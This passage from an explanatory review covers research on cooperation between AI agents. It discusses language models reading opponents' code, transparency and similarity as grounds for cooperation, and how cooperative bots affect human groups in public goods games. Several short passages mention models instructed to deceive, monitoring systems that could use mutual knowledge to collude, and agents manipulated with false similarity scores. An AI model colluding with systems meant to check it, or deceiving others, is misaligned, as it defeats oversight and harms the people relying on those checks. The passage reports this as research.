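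Ordinary code is much harder to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) mentions a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, but the top finishers ignored it because analysing it was unreliable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to judge what an opponent's code will do, without requiring a formal proof.

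Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models can read such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. This is impressive, but an agent that misjudged one opponent in eight could still lose its principal a lot of money. In a separate experiment, models wrote programs for repeated games and could read their opponent's previous program. Models told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents.

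Reading code also helps only if the other agent runs the code it has shown. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program, so its partners will usually have only partial knowledge of how it behaves. Duclaux and colleagues modelled such partial knowledge and found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They see this partly as a warning, because systems meant to check each other could use the same knowledge to collude. A designer may therefore want agents that people can inspect but that know little about each other.

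Agents could also cooperate because they are similar. If two copies of a model usually make the same choice, a copy that decides to cooperate has reason to expect that the other will too. In a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, an agent that treats the two choices as linked in this way expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting if the chance that the choices match is above two thirds.

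Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperated more when told that their partner was more similar to them. But arbitrary similarity scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful test, and the models tended to overestimate their similarity to others. Someone could exploit this by giving an agent a false score. Similarity is also a weak basis for cooperation between people and AI systems, because the two may make decisions very differently.

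### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

Many artificial agents will deal with people as well as with each other. The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* described research in which agents that always cooperated left human players no more cooperative. However, the players in the research paper, Hintze and Adami's *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), were simulated. The study evolved 1,024 strategies over 10,000 generations, with AI agents replacing some members of each five-player group.

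In an ordinary public goods game for five, a selfish player gains by contributing only if the multiplier m is above 5. Hintze and Adami tested whether three policies for the AI agents would lower this threshold:

- **The agents always cooperate.** Total contributions rose because the agents contributed, but the players still cooperated only when m was above about 5. Each player's own coin earned no more than before.
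- **Players control the agents.** Players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own coins. The threshold again stayed the same.
- **The agents copy the player.** The threshold fell, and it fell further as AI agents became more common.

Copying works because a player who contributes also causes the agents to contribute. If AI agents make up a share a of the other players in a group of n, contributing pays when

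m > n / (1 + a(n − 1)).

Suppose m is 3 and two of the other four members are AI agents. If the agents always cooperate, a player who adds a coin gets back 3/5, or 0.6, of a coin. If the agents copy the player, they add two more coins, and the player gets back 9/5, or 1.8.

| AI agents among the other four | Multiplier needed when they copy the player |
|---|---|
| **None** | 5 |
| **One** | 2.5 |
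| **Two** | 1.67 |
| **Three** | 1.25 |
| **Four** | 1 |

The agents in this model copy a player's choice in the same round and without mistakes, which tit-for-tat can't do. The model also scores only one player in each game, the one the agents copy. In a real group, an agent couldn't copy everyone if people chose differently. The model doesn't specify who would pay for the agents' contributions.

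Unconditional helpers do better in other simulations. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared AI agents that help everyone with agents that help only cooperators. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, a defector scores 1 point more than a cooperator against an agent that helps everyone, and 2 points less against one that discriminates. Discriminating agents produced more cooperation when the simulated people paid close attention to payoffs. But when people copied others with little regard for payoffs, unconditional helpers produced more, because they gave people more examples of cooperation to copy. Hintze and Adami's players never copied the AI agents, so cooperative agents could not influence them in this way.

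Helpful agents can even reduce cooperation. In Si, He and colleagues' *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024), bots that mostly cooperated increased cooperation when simulated people paid little attention to payoffs. When the simulated people closely imitated the most successful players and dealt only with their neighbours, the same bots reduced cooperation in two of the three versions of the model.

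These models give different results because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn, so experiments with real people are more informative. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* reports a public goods experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Bots that influenced which partners people chose raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, and they did better than bots that played tit-for-tat. This is probably because changing partners can isolate a free rider, whereas tit-for-tat in a group also penalises cooperators.
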